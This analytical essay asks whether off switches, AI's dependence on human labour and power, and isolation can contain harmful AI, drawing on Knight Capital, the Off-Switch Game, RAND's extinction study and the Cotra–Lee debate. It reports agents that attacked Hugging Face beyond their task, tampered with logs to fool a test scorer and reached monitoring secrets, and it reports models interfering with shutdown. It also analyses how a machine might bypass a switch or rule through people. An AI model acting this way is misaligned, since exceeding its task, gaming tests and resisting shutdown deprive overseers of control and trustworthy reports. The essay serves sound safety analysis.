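A hospital that distrusts a machine's diagnosis can ignore it, and whoever controls the building can also cut the machine's electricity. Being able to cut the power is probably the best practical argument for confinement, because a machine that stays in one place needs power there. The mathematician Alan Turing considered "turning off the power at strategic moments" in a 1951 radio talk, though he did not find the idea very comforting. Russell thinks "we can always just switch it off" may be AI researchers' most common reply to warnings about superintelligent machines.

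As Wiener pointed out, an operator with a working switch also has to learn in time that she should use it. For the switch to prevent harm, four conditions must hold:

1. Somebody notices that something is wrong, and either controls the switch or can alert the person who does.
2. That person acts before most of the damage has happened.
3. She can reach every running copy of the system.
4. She is willing to bear the cost of stopping it.

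If each condition had a 90% chance of holding, independently of the others, all four would hold only about 66% of the time. In practice, the conditions are not independent. For example, people may be slower to conclude that a system has gone wrong if stopping it would be expensive.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in shares listed in the United States. On 1 August 2012, one of its programs sent unwanted orders for about 45 minutes, and Knight lost more than $460 million. These details come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock markets. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

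The program was a router, which split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. Knight's technicians had installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers, but one technician missed the eighth. That server still held a feature that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The feature had counted the shares traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete, but in 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere without retesting the feature. The new code reused the setting that had switched the old feature on. On 1 August, when orders arrived with that setting, seven servers handled them correctly, but the eighth ran the old feature and kept sending orders to the exchanges without checking whether the customer's order had already been filled.

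The router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and owed about $3.15 billion of shares it had sold without owning. It made more than half of the trades in 37 stocks whose prices moved by over 10%, so other investors also paid or received the wrong prices.

People had several chances to stop this sooner. From about 8:01 that morning, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but the emails were not designed as alerts, and staff did not generally read them. When the market opened at 9:30, senior staff saw huge positions building up in one account. But the account collected trades from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where these were coming from. Their monitoring screen did not show the account's limit and fell behind when trading was heavy.

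Knight's technicians then looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which set off the old feature on those servers too. The SEC concluded that Knight had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

The router had no goals, hid nothing and did not resist being switched off. Somebody noticed the problem almost at once, but Knight still lost an average of about $10 million a minute while the router ran. Knight's staff tried to repair the system before stopping it, as people naturally do when a repair seems close and stopping would interrupt customers' business.

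A defender of the off switch can reply that it could work automatically, without waiting for a person to react. Knight had given the account a limit of $2 million but had not connected the limit to anything that could stop the orders. If the unwanted positions built up at an even pace, they would have passed $2 million in less than a second, and an automatic cut-off could have stopped the router then. This is a good answer to Wiener's worry about human reaction times, but only for dangers that somebody has thought to measure. In October 2011, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks used leftover test data by mistake. It took steps to prevent that mistake but did not ask whether other systems could send wrong orders.

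### Who notices, and who holds the switch

At Knight, people knew about the problem but not its source. In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI could have switched the agents off but did not know that it needed to. Hugging Face took about two days to lock the agents out, and OpenAI took nine days to discover that they were its own, compared with 45 minutes at Knight.

Hugging Face could shut the intruders out of its own systems but could not cut the power to OpenAI's chips, so the switch could help only if OpenAI learned of the intrusion from Hugging Face. Timing also mattered, because the agents spread through several parts of the network over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a staff member within minutes on any day of the week.

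A machine can also make it harder for people to notice what it is doing. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the outside investigators told Fortune about a large project by the agents to tamper with the logs of their own actions, as part of their efforts to fool the test's scorer. One agent often coordinated this work and assigned tasks to others. The agents were trying to deceive an automatic scorer rather than the security staff, but staff investigating an incident may have to rely on the same logs. Axios reported that agents inside OpenAI's network also gained access to 956 stored secrets, including login details connected with the company's security monitoring. An intruder with such details might be able to interfere with an alarm, though Axios does not report that the agents tried.

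### Reaching every copy

A company can stop a model quickly if it controls all the computers that run it. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, because it was concerned that users could bypass Fable 5's safeguards. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check its users' nationality. The suspension also affected customers who used Fable 5 through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

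Nobody could switch off every copy of a model whose weights are public. When Hugging Face investigated the July attack, the commercial models it tried first refused to process the attackers' commands, because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, and ran it on its own computers. If GLM-5.2's developer found something dangerous in the model, it could publish a warning and stop offering the download, but it could not switch off Hugging Face's copy or anyone else's. Nobody would have a complete list of the buildings that held copies.

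OpenAI had a much easier task in July because it had never released the research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI (2026) reports that after the incident it deactivated the model, encrypted it and barred its researchers from using it. The agents had set up programs on public services to help control the attack, and these programs could move between services. But the programs were not copies of the model, so OpenAI could stop the agents without finding every program.

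### What stops when the machine stops

Even people who can reach every copy of a system may decide that stopping it would do more harm than letting it run. Suppose stopping it would cost £10 million, and letting it run might cause £500 million of damage that stopping would prevent. Stopping is worthwhile on average if the chance of the damage is above 10 ÷ 500, or 2%. If customers come to rely on the system so heavily that stopping it costs £100 million, the chance has to be above 20%. The same warning signs might then justify stopping the system in its first year but not in its fifth.

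A company that considers only its own losses will wait even longer. If £400 million of the damage would fall on other people, the company compares the £10 million cost of stopping with the remaining £100 million, and stops only if the chance of damage is above 10%. Fines and lawsuits can lower this threshold by making the company pay for more of the damage.

The Fable 5 suspension was a fairly mild test of people's willingness to switch a machine off. It lasted 19 days. Anthropic wanted its product back, and its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objected to recalling a commercial model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". But the company had released the model only three days before the order, so few customers can have come to depend on it, and Anthropic's other models remained available.

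The US Department of Defense, which had been using Claude for longer, found it harder to stop. In February 2026, President Trump ordered the government to stop using Anthropic's products but gave the Pentagon six months to do so (Ma, 2026, *Trump orders U.S. government to stop using Anthropic*). Replacing one model with another on a classified network takes minutes, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, but retraining people who have learned to rely on the old one takes much longer. Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) reported that some military users were slow to comply, while others were preparing to go back to Claude because they expected the dispute to end. Approving the replacement systems could also take months. The order arose from a dispute with Anthropic, and commanders would presumably act faster if a system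 were firing at their own troops. But people who doubt that a system is dangerous may well delay stopping it, as some of these users did.

Some companies do accept very large costs. When intruders attacked Jaguar Land Rover in 2025, the British carmaker said it had limited the damage by "proactively shutting down our systems" (Paganini, 2025, *Cyberattack on Jaguar Land Rover inflicts $2.5B loss on UK economy*). Its British factories, which normally made about 1,000 cars a day (Hallam, 2025, *Jaguar cyberattack the UK's most expensive to date*), stopped production for five weeks. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a non-profit, estimated that the incident affected 5,000 businesses and would cost £1.9 billion (MCAC, 2025, *Jaguar Land Rover hack is costliest cyber attack in UK history*). That figure combines the cost of the attack with the cost of the shutdown, so we cannot tell how much more or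 less the company would have lost by leaving its systems on.

The carmaker's decision is good evidence that people will shut systems down when they are sure they are under attack. OpenAI's staff were less sure on 27 June, when they looked into a security alert and let the test continue. An off switch is most useful early, before much damage has happened, but that is also when the evidence is weakest and stopping is hardest to justify.

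### Would the machine let people use the switch?

Knight's router did nothing to keep itself running, but a more capable machine might. Russell argues that almost any objective gives a machine a reason to avoid being stopped. In tests in 2025 and 2026, some models sometimes interfered with attempts to shut them down. How often they did so depended heavily on the model and its instructions.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked whether designers could give a machine a reason to leave the switch alone. Russell was one of the authors. In their model, a robot is considering an action that is worth some amount U to a person. U may be positive or negative, and the person knows it but the robot does not. The robot's only aim is to do what is best for the person, and it has three options:

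- It can act at once and bypass the switch. This is worth E[U], the average of the possible values of U, weighted by their probabilities.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can tell the person what it plans to do and wait. If she always decides correctly, she will allow the action when U is positive and press the switch when U is negative, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)].

Suppose an AI agent that runs a warehouse is considering throwing out some old stock. It believes there is an 80% chance that the owner wants the space, in which case the action is worth +10, and a 20% chance that she has promised the stock to a customer, in which case it is worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20, or 4. Waiting for the owner to decide is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0, or 8, because she will switch the agent off if she has promised the stock. The agent therefore does better by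 letting her switch it off, even though it thinks she will probably approve.

Real owners make mistakes. If the owner decides wrongly with probability e, whichever value is the true one, she allows the good action with probability 1 − e and the bad one with probability e. Waiting is then worth 8(1 − e) − 4e, or 8 − 12e. Bypassing her is worth 4, so waiting is better only if e is below one third. If she is wrong half the time, for example, waiting is worth only 2.

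Suppose instead that the agent is certain that throwing out the stock is worth 4, the previous average. Acting is still worth 4, but waiting is worth 4(1 − e), so even a 1% chance that the owner makes a mistake lowers the value of waiting to 3.96. The agent would therefore act without waiting for the owner, even if she is almost always right. In this model, a machine has a reason to accept being switched off only if it is unsure what the person wants and trusts her to know better.

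Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did not think a machine should always defer to a person. Their example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch, because the car has little doubt about what it should do and the toddler would be a poor judge of its driving.

They also considered a person who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake, and who allows an action with probability 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means a less reliable person. If β is 10, the warehouse owner would wrongly stop the good action about 27% of the time and wrongly allow the bad one about 12% of the time. Waiting would be worth about 5.4, which is still better than acting.

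Designers cannot simply make a machine as uncertain as possible about what its owner wants, because it would then have no basis for choosing which plan to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that making a robot more uncertain than the evidence justified reduced its value to the person, and that the loss grew when the robot had more actions to choose from. A company whose customers want useful products therefore has some reason to make its machines too confident.

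### How far the model applies

The game assumes that the person understands the proposed action well enough to judge it, and that waiting for her decision has no drawbacks. If the warehouse agent had to wait for approval thousands of times a day, its owner would probably start approving its plans without reading them.

The game is also played only once, and the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that the second of these is an important limitation. Suppose the warehouse agent could disable the switch, then look in the order book and learn for certain whether the owner had promised the stock to a customer. It could then get the full value of 8 without her, which is better than 8 − 12e whenever she might make a mistake.

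Yudkowsky has made a related objection. Once a machine has learned everything it thinks it can from a person, it learns nothing new from her decisions and has no further reason to defer to her. She most needs the switch if the machine has learned the wrong thing, but it would still have no reason to let her use it.

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), Ryan Carey objected that a programmer's error can remove the machine's reason to obey. Suppose the warehouse agent's programmer forgot that customers might have reserved old stock, so the agent believes its action can only be worth +10. It expects no benefit from waiting and will treat the owner's attempt to stop it as her mistake. Carey argued that designers should look for systems that obey a shutdown command even when other parts of the program are wrong.

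*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) argued that the original calculations for unreliable people relied on unrealistic assumptions about the robot's beliefs and the pattern of human mistakes. It offered a method that works under other assumptions. This makes the model more general, but it still applies only to a robot whose goal is what is best for the person.

Today's AI agents may not meet that requirement. In July, many of OpenAI's agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and then joined the attack. The robot in the game would have told someone its plan and waited for an answer. The agents behaved more like machines trying to pass a test than ones trying to find out what the people who set it wanted. A machine trying to pass a test gains nothing by waiting for an answer that would probably be no.

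## Does dependence on human hands, power and repairs limit the damage?

A machine that ignores its owner's wishes still needs people to operate the power stations that supply its electricity and to replace its chips when they fail. The strongest form of the popular claim is that software may cause outages and losses, but a system without a body cannot keep itself running, so it cannot overpower or outlast society.

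### Bodies, resources and tools

The researcher Blair Fix argues on his blog, Economics from the Top Down, that the existential risk from an AI is "precisely zero" until it has a body that maintains and reproduces itself. He was writing after technology leaders had published open letters warning that AI could cause human extinction. A person depends on a supply chain for food, but also on cells that turn it into energy without her knowing how. Fix borrows Dennett's phrase "competence without comprehension" for such abilities, which he attributes to billions of years of trial and error, and says machines have none of them. He thinks that if people cut the power and stopped the repairs at the data centre that runs ChatGPT, its intelligence would last "a few seconds at best".

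Cutting the power would stop a computer almost at once, although many data centres have batteries and diesel generators. If repairs stopped instead, the computer might run for months, failing gradually as its parts wore out. Fix also suspects that only evolution can produce a self-sustaining body. That may be true of a single robot that heals as an animal does, but a robot with a broken arm does not need to heal if another robot can fit a new one. Machines would then have to run the mines, factories and power stations needed to make the arms. Fix is right that this is an immense task, but it is an engineering task and need not take a billion years.

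Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, considers whether a rogue AI could conquer the world rather than whether it could survive. He argues that controlling the world takes manpower, infrastructure and natural resources, and that a rogue AI would start with none of these. In a discussion with readers, he imagined an AI with a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million remote workers that wanted to build an army. It would need a permit to build a large factory almost anywhere in the developed world, and the local authorities would want to meet the chief executive. The workers would realise they were making killer robots, and some would report it. On a deserted Pacific island, the AI would first have to build a port and an airport, and somebody would notice the deliveries. Small secret workshops could make rifles but not the heavy equipment for a global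 war. Lee admitted that a superintelligent machine might think of something he could not, but he expected people to stop any such project long before it threatened the world.

This is a good argument against an AI that builds an army from nothing, but a weaker one against an AI that takes over machinery people have already built. One reader pointed out that a system in control of an Amazon warehouse could send goods anywhere, because the staff follow the computer's packing instructions. Someone replied that the example was interesting, but asked how control of a warehouse would lead to taking over the world. Lee himself proposes that people should keep control of the physical world, so his reassurance depends on their continuing to choose to do so.

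In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society without becoming anything like a separate species. They distinguish a system's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change its surroundings. They argue that human power comes from using tools, not from raw intelligence. A builder today is probably no cleverer than one in ancient Egypt, but she can move far more earth because she has an excavator. On this view, a model does not gain power just by scoring better on tests. People have to give it tools, and they can limit its power by auditing what it does, adding automatic cut-offs, and granting each program only the access its task requires.

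Capability is different from power, but a system can use its capabilities to gain power, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had neglected some of the controls that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, so the attack shows that people may not apply those controls, but not that the controls fail. Narayanan and Kapoor describe their thesis as partly a prescription for how to treat AI, and that part depends on people following it.

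### RAND's attempt to describe an extinction

The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, examined the most extreme case, human extinction, in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, explained it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and they did not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction.

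They considered three methods:

- Nuclear war would probably leave survivors, even if an AI could launch all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. There are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs.
- A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The team thought that a combination of diseases could probably kill nearly everyone, but the AI would still have to find communities that had cut themselves off.
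- Carbon dioxide would not make the whole planet uninhabitable, because people could move towards the poles. A few hundred million tonnes of much stronger greenhouse gases could. That is less than the mass of plastic that people produce in a year.

The team concluded that extinction by any of these methods would be extremely hard to cause and could not happen by accident. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report's verdict on each method. The researchers found "no plausible way" for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. They were unable to say whether disease was a likely extinction risk, but could not rule it out. They called the greenhouse gases a true extinction threat that might disprove their hypothesis, although they were unsure what part AI would play.

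The study is useful because it replaces a vague fear with a list of obstacles. But its three scenarios cannot cover everything an AI might do, and its standard of proof was so high that a war killing half of humanity would not have counted against its hypothesis.

RAND also listed four things an AI would need for any of these plans. A fixed location does little to prevent three of them:

| What the AI would need | Does a fixed location prevent it? | What could prevent it |
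|---|---|---|
| The objective of causing extinction | No | Training and instructions that don't lead to such an objective |
| Control of key physical systems | No, if it has a network connection | Keeping those systems disconnected from it |
| The ability to persuade or deceive people | No, if people read its output | Limiting who reads it and what they may do with it |
| The ability to keep running without people | Only while no robots elsewhere can maintain it | Continuing to rely on people for mining, manufacturing and power |

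Vermeer's team thought an AI would fail if it lacked any one of the four. The last is therefore enough for the defender's case against extinction, since no AI system can now keep running without people. But that dependence has little to do with being confined to a data centre. If capable robots already worked in power stations and chip factories, an AI could direct them over a network without moving its own hardware.

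An AI's need to keep running is also clearer in some scenarios than in others. After a pandemic, it would have to keep hunting for survivors as the power failed. The strong greenhouse gases last for hundreds or thousands of years, so they could keep heating the planet after the AI had stopped. The Sociable lists three minimum requirements for the greenhouse gas scenario, and surviving without human maintainers is not one of them.

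### Ruling through other people

Critics of the dependence argument think a machine could depend on people and still rule them, as a dictator does. A dictator does not generate his own electricity or grow his own food, and he could not defeat a regiment by himself. He rules because soldiers, officials and engineers carry out his orders. The workers at the power station could cut off the palace's electricity, but they rarely do. Many of these people keep obeying because each expects the others to obey and fears punishment if he alone refuses.

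*Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory's reply to RAND, makes a similar point. People who seize power seldom kill everyone in the territory they want. In 1940, the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, and the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, then surrendered. The reply argues that once an AI had control, it could take as long as it liked to do anything else it wanted.

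Rotterdam is good evidence that conquest does not require many deaths, but weak evidence that a machine could conquer a country, because the German army had already invaded the Netherlands and had aircraft to bomb the next city. A machine in a data centre would need someone to supply its aircraft. Dictators also usually begin with an army or a party whose members expect to share in the rewards. An AI can hire people, as the one managing the San Francisco shop did, but people willing to stock shelves for it may well refuse to fight for it.

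The comparison is much stronger if the machine has powerful human allies. A government that used AI to watch its citizens and direct its police would keep the power stations running in its own interest. The machine would still depend on people, but those people would be on its side, so its dependence would do little to protect everyone else.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, had already written on Planned Obsolescence in January 2026 that AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep firm control while still needing people for important physical tasks. She and Lee later debated the matter in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, published in the magazine *Asterisk*. They discussed a society in which an AI makes the decisions and directs people through cameras and earpieces that they wear. Lee accepted that this could become possible a decade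 or more before robots could do everything people can, though he hoped that nobody would put up with it.

Cotra and Lee disagreed about how many people such an AI would need. Cotra thought it might eventually manage with thousands of people, if machines did nearly all the work. Lee thought that was far too few, because the work is spread across the world. If a factory needs a metal from a mine in Chile, and a robot there can do only 99% of the job, somebody has to be in Chile to do the rest.

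Cotra guesses that AI systems today need tens of millions of people, who would be hard to bribe or threaten. A few hundred would be much easier to control. Dependence on many people therefore protects society better than dependence on a small group, even though the machine would stop in either case if all its helpers quit.

### What robots can do

Lee's original article listed jobs that few if any robots were agile enough to do, including repairing overhead power lines and underground cables, driving delivery trucks and replacing failed servers. Keeping a data centre running depends on most of these jobs.

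Power companies have started to give robots some of this work. Banyan Hill's *The U.S. Might Not Be Ready for the Next Phase of AI*, an investment newsletter, says China's State Grid plans to have about 8,500 robots on its network by 2026, at a cost of $1 billion. About 5,000 would be four-legged machines that patrol rough ground. About 3,000 two-armed robots on wheels would operate and repair equipment inside facilities, and 500 humanoid robots would do dangerous jobs such as work on ultra-high-voltage lines. gentic.news' *China Deploys Robotic Electricians for High Voltage Grid Maintenance* reports that robots already inspect live lines and install wires on them.

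Neither report is strong evidence that the robots can work alone. One describes only a plan, in which most of the machines would look for faults rather than repair them. The other involves fitting a wire to a standing line, which is a fairly predictable job. Storm repairs are less predictable, since a crew may find a broken pole under a fallen tree at the end of a flooded road. Steel for Fuel's *On linemen, robots, hands, and brains* says this kind of work has more exceptions than rules, and that robots are "at least one more giant leap" from doing it.

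Humanoid robots could in principle take over such jobs without anyone redesigning the equipment. Cotra said that manufacturers were producing thousands or tens of thousands of them, but that the robots were not yet very useful. She thinks the main reason is poor control software. If she is right, better AI could make existing bodies much more useful. Lee gives more weight to the robots' physical limits. A human hand has many touch sensors and can pick up an egg without crushing it. A human body can also work for decades, while a prototype robot might need recharging after an hour or two and repairs after a few days. Brooks, the roboticist who insisted that intelligence needs a body, calls it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect humanoids to do manual work as well as people, and more cheaply, within decades.

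Businesses also have less reason to automate the last part of a task than the rest of it. If a machine bolted to the floor can do nearly all of the work, a factory owner can hire someone to bring it the parts, and may never need a humanoid. Automating 99% of the work is then almost as good for her as automating all of it. But an AI that had to survive without people would need the remaining 1% automated too, because a power station that needs a worker once a month will stop if no worker ever comes.

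### When could AI do without people?

Cotra calls an AI population self-sufficient if it could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely after all humans suddenly died. The AI systems would need robots to maintain the power stations and data centres. To grow, they would also have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build new data centres and power stations. Eventually they would have to find new materials and cope with pollution from their own industry.

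In January 2026, Cotra thought this might happen within five years and was more likely than not within ten. Lee gave it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate was 50 years, with a 10% or 20% chance that it would never happen. Both forecasts are informed judgements rather than results of a detailed model of the industries involved. Cotra said she would like somebody to make such a model by counting how many people producing AI now requires and tracking the number over time.

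Lee's best evidence is the slow spread of robots that already work. Six years before the debate, he saw small robots delivering lunches on a university campus and expected them to be everywhere soon. The company behind them had since grown, but the robots were still not everywhere. He also pointed to tacit knowledge, the skills that people have never written down. If everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, he thought the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories.

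Cotra replied that companies would train AI systems to do this work because it would be profitable, and that more intelligent systems could learn the rest by reading, experimenting and making mistakes. She also thought an advanced AI might skip conventional robots and design tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee did not rule this out but thought it might take decades. Cotra's forecast depends on rapid progress in both software and machinery. Lee assumes that earlier delays are a good guide to the future, even though AI itself may speed up the engineering. His case has firmer evidence because those delays are on record, but the pace of AI progress since 2024 is a reason not to be very confident in it.

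A self-sufficient machine population would still be fragile in ways that people are not. Techno-Science's *Is AI dependent on humanity for its survival?* points out that the robots in a chip factory would need chips themselves, so if everything stopped at once, there might be nothing left to restart it. A severe solar storm might cause such a failure. The article cites a 2017 study that estimated a 3% to 10.3% chance of a storm like the one in 1859 in any ten years, and says a global blackout is therefore almost certain over several centuries. At a constant rate, though, the chance of at least one such storm in 300 years would be about 60% to 96%, and a storm might not destroy every machine. An AI could also store spare equipment where a storm would not damage it. The machines' fragility is a reason to doubt that they would outlast humanity by thousands of years, but it gives people alive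 today little protection.

### How much harm does dependence prevent?

Most harm to society happens long before a machine would need repairs. Knight Capital's order router did its damage in 45 minutes, using power that Knight supplied. The people who maintain a harmful system often do not know what it is doing, or want it to run for other reasons, so its dependence on them does not restrain it.

A machine also doesn't have to survive the damage it causes. A Plebe's Site says an AI would be unlikely to cut off a country's electricity because it would lose its own. That would restrain only a machine that foresaw the loss and had a reason to keep running. Some of OpenAI's agents volunteered for experiments that might end their runs, and a faulty system could black out a city without representing the consequences. A data centre with its own generators might keep running for a day after the lifts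 and water pumps had stopped.

Dependence gives more protection against a lasting takeover, because people would have time to notice and withdraw their labour. It protects less if they can't agree that something is wrong or can't act together. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged that today's systems are not capable of making humanity lose control. They would have to become much better at planning, hiding their actions, getting access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. At present, these limited abilities help prevent a takeover, as does dependence on people.

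For now, AI's dependence on people for labour, power and repairs keeps the damage short of human extinction or replacement by a machine civilisation. An AI that tried to kill everyone today would probably stop running before it finished, and would stop soon afterwards if it did finish.

Society could also be harmed without a takeover, and without any moment when people would think of withdrawing their labour. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes an economy in which AI does more and more of the work and people have a shrinking share of the money to spend. Companies might then find it more profitable to use land and energy for AI than to produce food or housing, until some necessities became too expensive for most people. Fix rejects a related fear, that AI will cause lasting mass unemployment. He argues that companies get their revenue from people with wages, so if they stopped paying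 people they would lose their customers and stop investing in machines. But as a reader of his blog objected, one company can cut its own wage bill and still sell to other companies' workers, so each has a reason to keep cutting. *Gradual Disempowerment* also assumes that much of the spending would no longer come from ordinary consumers. The outcome is far from certain, because governments could tax the companies and share out the income. But workers would have less power to insist on this if nobody needed their labour.

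### Will the protection last?

*Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) calls dependence on human-controlled resources "neither binary nor permanent", because it can decline as machines take over more of industry. The paper is about machines building an industrial base in space, which by its estimate could take several decades to a century, but dependence can decline in the same way on Earth.

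Suppose AI systems now need 30 million people, and automation halves that number every three years. After 15 halvings, or 45 years, they would need fewer than 1,000. If the number halved every year, that would take 15 years. Both rates are invented, and the last halvings would probably be the slowest because the jobs left would be the hardest to automate.

Machines' dependence on people could end without an AI plotting to end it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how AI and dextrous robots could make the parts for more robots, factories and power stations, until industry could keep growing without human labour. At first, AI systems could design the robots and manage the people who build them. Companies and governments would have ordinary reasons to pay for each step, such as lower costs or fewer electricians killed on live lines. In a paper on combining AI with advanced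 robots, RAND found no straightforward way for regulators to limit dangerous combinations without also holding back innovation.

People could choose to keep machines dependent on them. One of Lee's readers suggested banning robots with human-level dexterity, partly so that computers would still need people to maintain them. Another thought it would be enough to require an on-site operator to control every repair robot, with each operator controlling up to ten. The first reader replied that inspectors could easily see whether a robot had dextrous hands, but not whether it had a hidden wireless connection. A ban would therefore be easier to enforce, but it would also cost far more, and any country that ignored it could have the cheaper robots.

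## How much protection would strict isolation give, and at what cost?

A ban on dextrous robots would keep machines dependent on people, but a connected machine could still cause an outage tomorrow. Strict isolation would prevent that. A defender of confinement can therefore drop the claim that present AI systems are harmless and argue that people should keep powerful ones behind an air gap. This position is much better, but isolation would make those systems much less useful, because they usually need the same connections that let them do harm.

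### One model in four settings

Suppose a public laboratory has a model that is very good at designing antibiotics. It could run the model in any of four settings:

- Sealed: the computer has no network connection, and nobody reads its outputs.
- Expert readers: the computer still has no connection, but five trained chemists read the designs and decide which to make.
- Approved actions: the model can order chemicals and operate the laboratory's robots, but a person must approve each action first.
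- Open tools: the model does all this without asking, and can also browse the web, send emails and run programs it has written.

| Setting | Harms that remain | Uses lost |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed | Accidents at the site, such as a fire; theft of the weights | All of them |
| Expert readers | The same, plus dangerous designs that the chemists fail to recognise, and misuse by one of them | Work that needs speed, live data or many users |
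| Approved actions | The same, plus harmful actions that a reviewer approves by mistake, and steps that look harmless but do damage together | Work that needs more actions than people can review |
| Open tools | The same, plus break-ins, persuasion of strangers and mistakes that nobody sees in time | Very few |

Taking away an AI system's open tools and letting only experts read its output removes most of the ways it could harm society. The model can no longer break into another company, and it can mislead only five chemists rather than a million strangers. One bad design could still reach many patients, but drug trials would catch many bad designs even if the chemists trusted the model too much. Trials would not stop a chemist who deliberately asks the model for a poison.

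Approving each action becomes expensive as the model gets faster. If it proposes 2,000 actions a day and a reviewer needs a minute for each, the reviews take about 33 hours, or about five people's working days. At 100,000 actions a day, the laboratory would need about 240 reviewers. It would probably slow the model down or let people approve actions in batches without reading them, which would effectively give the model open tools.

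Isolation limits some uses of a machine far more than others. A mathematician who wants a proof loses little, because she needs only one document from it. An airline that wants to rebook 10,000 stranded passengers loses nearly all the benefit, which comes from changing thousands of tickets within minutes.

### Why not seal it completely?

The philosopher David Chalmers considered complete isolation in a 2010 essay on what might follow if machines began designing more intelligent machines. He imagined creating such machines inside a simulated world that nothing could leave, so that people could watch how they behaved before giving them access to ours. He concluded that a perfectly sealed world is either impossible or pointless, because a system is useful to us only if it affects us, and even observing it lets information out.

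The argument is sound, but it does not establish how much information has to get out. Ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish 1,024 possibilities. That is enough to pick the best of a thousand molecules that the chemists have already listed, but nowhere near enough to describe a complicated new one. An operator can therefore allow very little output for some tasks, but she then gives up the model's own ideas.

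Chalmers also thought that information must not get in, because a highly intelligent system that had read human texts could work out how to persuade somebody to release it. Language models learn from human texts, so they don't meet this condition. Chalmers thought that a machine vastly more intelligent than people would almost certainly get out if it wanted to. But he saw some value in imperfect isolation for earlier and weaker systems, because it would give people time to study them.

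The philosopher Nick Bostrom reached a similar view in *Superintelligence* (2014). He divided the ways of controlling a very intelligent machine into limits on what it can do and ways of shaping its goals. Confinement is one of the limits, along with weaker hardware and tripwires that shut the machine down if it does something dangerous. Bostrom regarded such limits as a temporary supplement to making the machine itself safe. Unless people intend to confine it forever, they will eventually have to rely on its goals.

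Confinement can usefully limit the damage while people find out whether they have made the machine safe. This works only if the machine's behaviour inside is a good guide to its behaviour outside. Even if a model designs good antibiotics for five careful chemists, for example, they still don't know what it would do if it could spend money.

### A theorem about containment

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argued that total containment is impossible even in principle. They call a machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting on the world when there is reason to predict that it will harm people, and lets it act otherwise. Such a strategy needs a test that can correctly determine, in finite time, whether running any given program on any given input would harm anyone. They proved that no such test can exist.

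The proof relies on the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop or run for ever. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can do this correctly in every case. If such a halting test existed, a programmer could use it to write a contrary program, which reads the text of any program and tests whether that program would stop if given its own text. The contrary program runs for ever if the answer is yes and stops if the answer is no. When given its own text, it therefore stops exactly if it does not stop. This is a contradiction, so the halting test cannot exist.

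The step from halting to harm is short:

1. Take any computation. It only calculates, so it cannot affect the outside world.
2. Write a program that runs this computation and, once it has finished, does something harmful, such as opening the gates of a dam above a town.
3. If the computation stops, the gates open. If it runs for ever, the program never reaches the harmful instruction. The program is therefore harmful exactly if the computation halts.
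4. A test that could always recognise harmful programs would therefore also solve the halting problem, which Turing showed to be impossible.

For example, the mathematician Christian Goldbach suggested in 1742, in effect, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, as 10 is 3 + 7. If the computation checks the even numbers in turn and stops at the first exception, the program will flood the town only if Goldbach was wrong. A safety inspector would therefore have to settle a question that mathematicians failed to answer for centuries.

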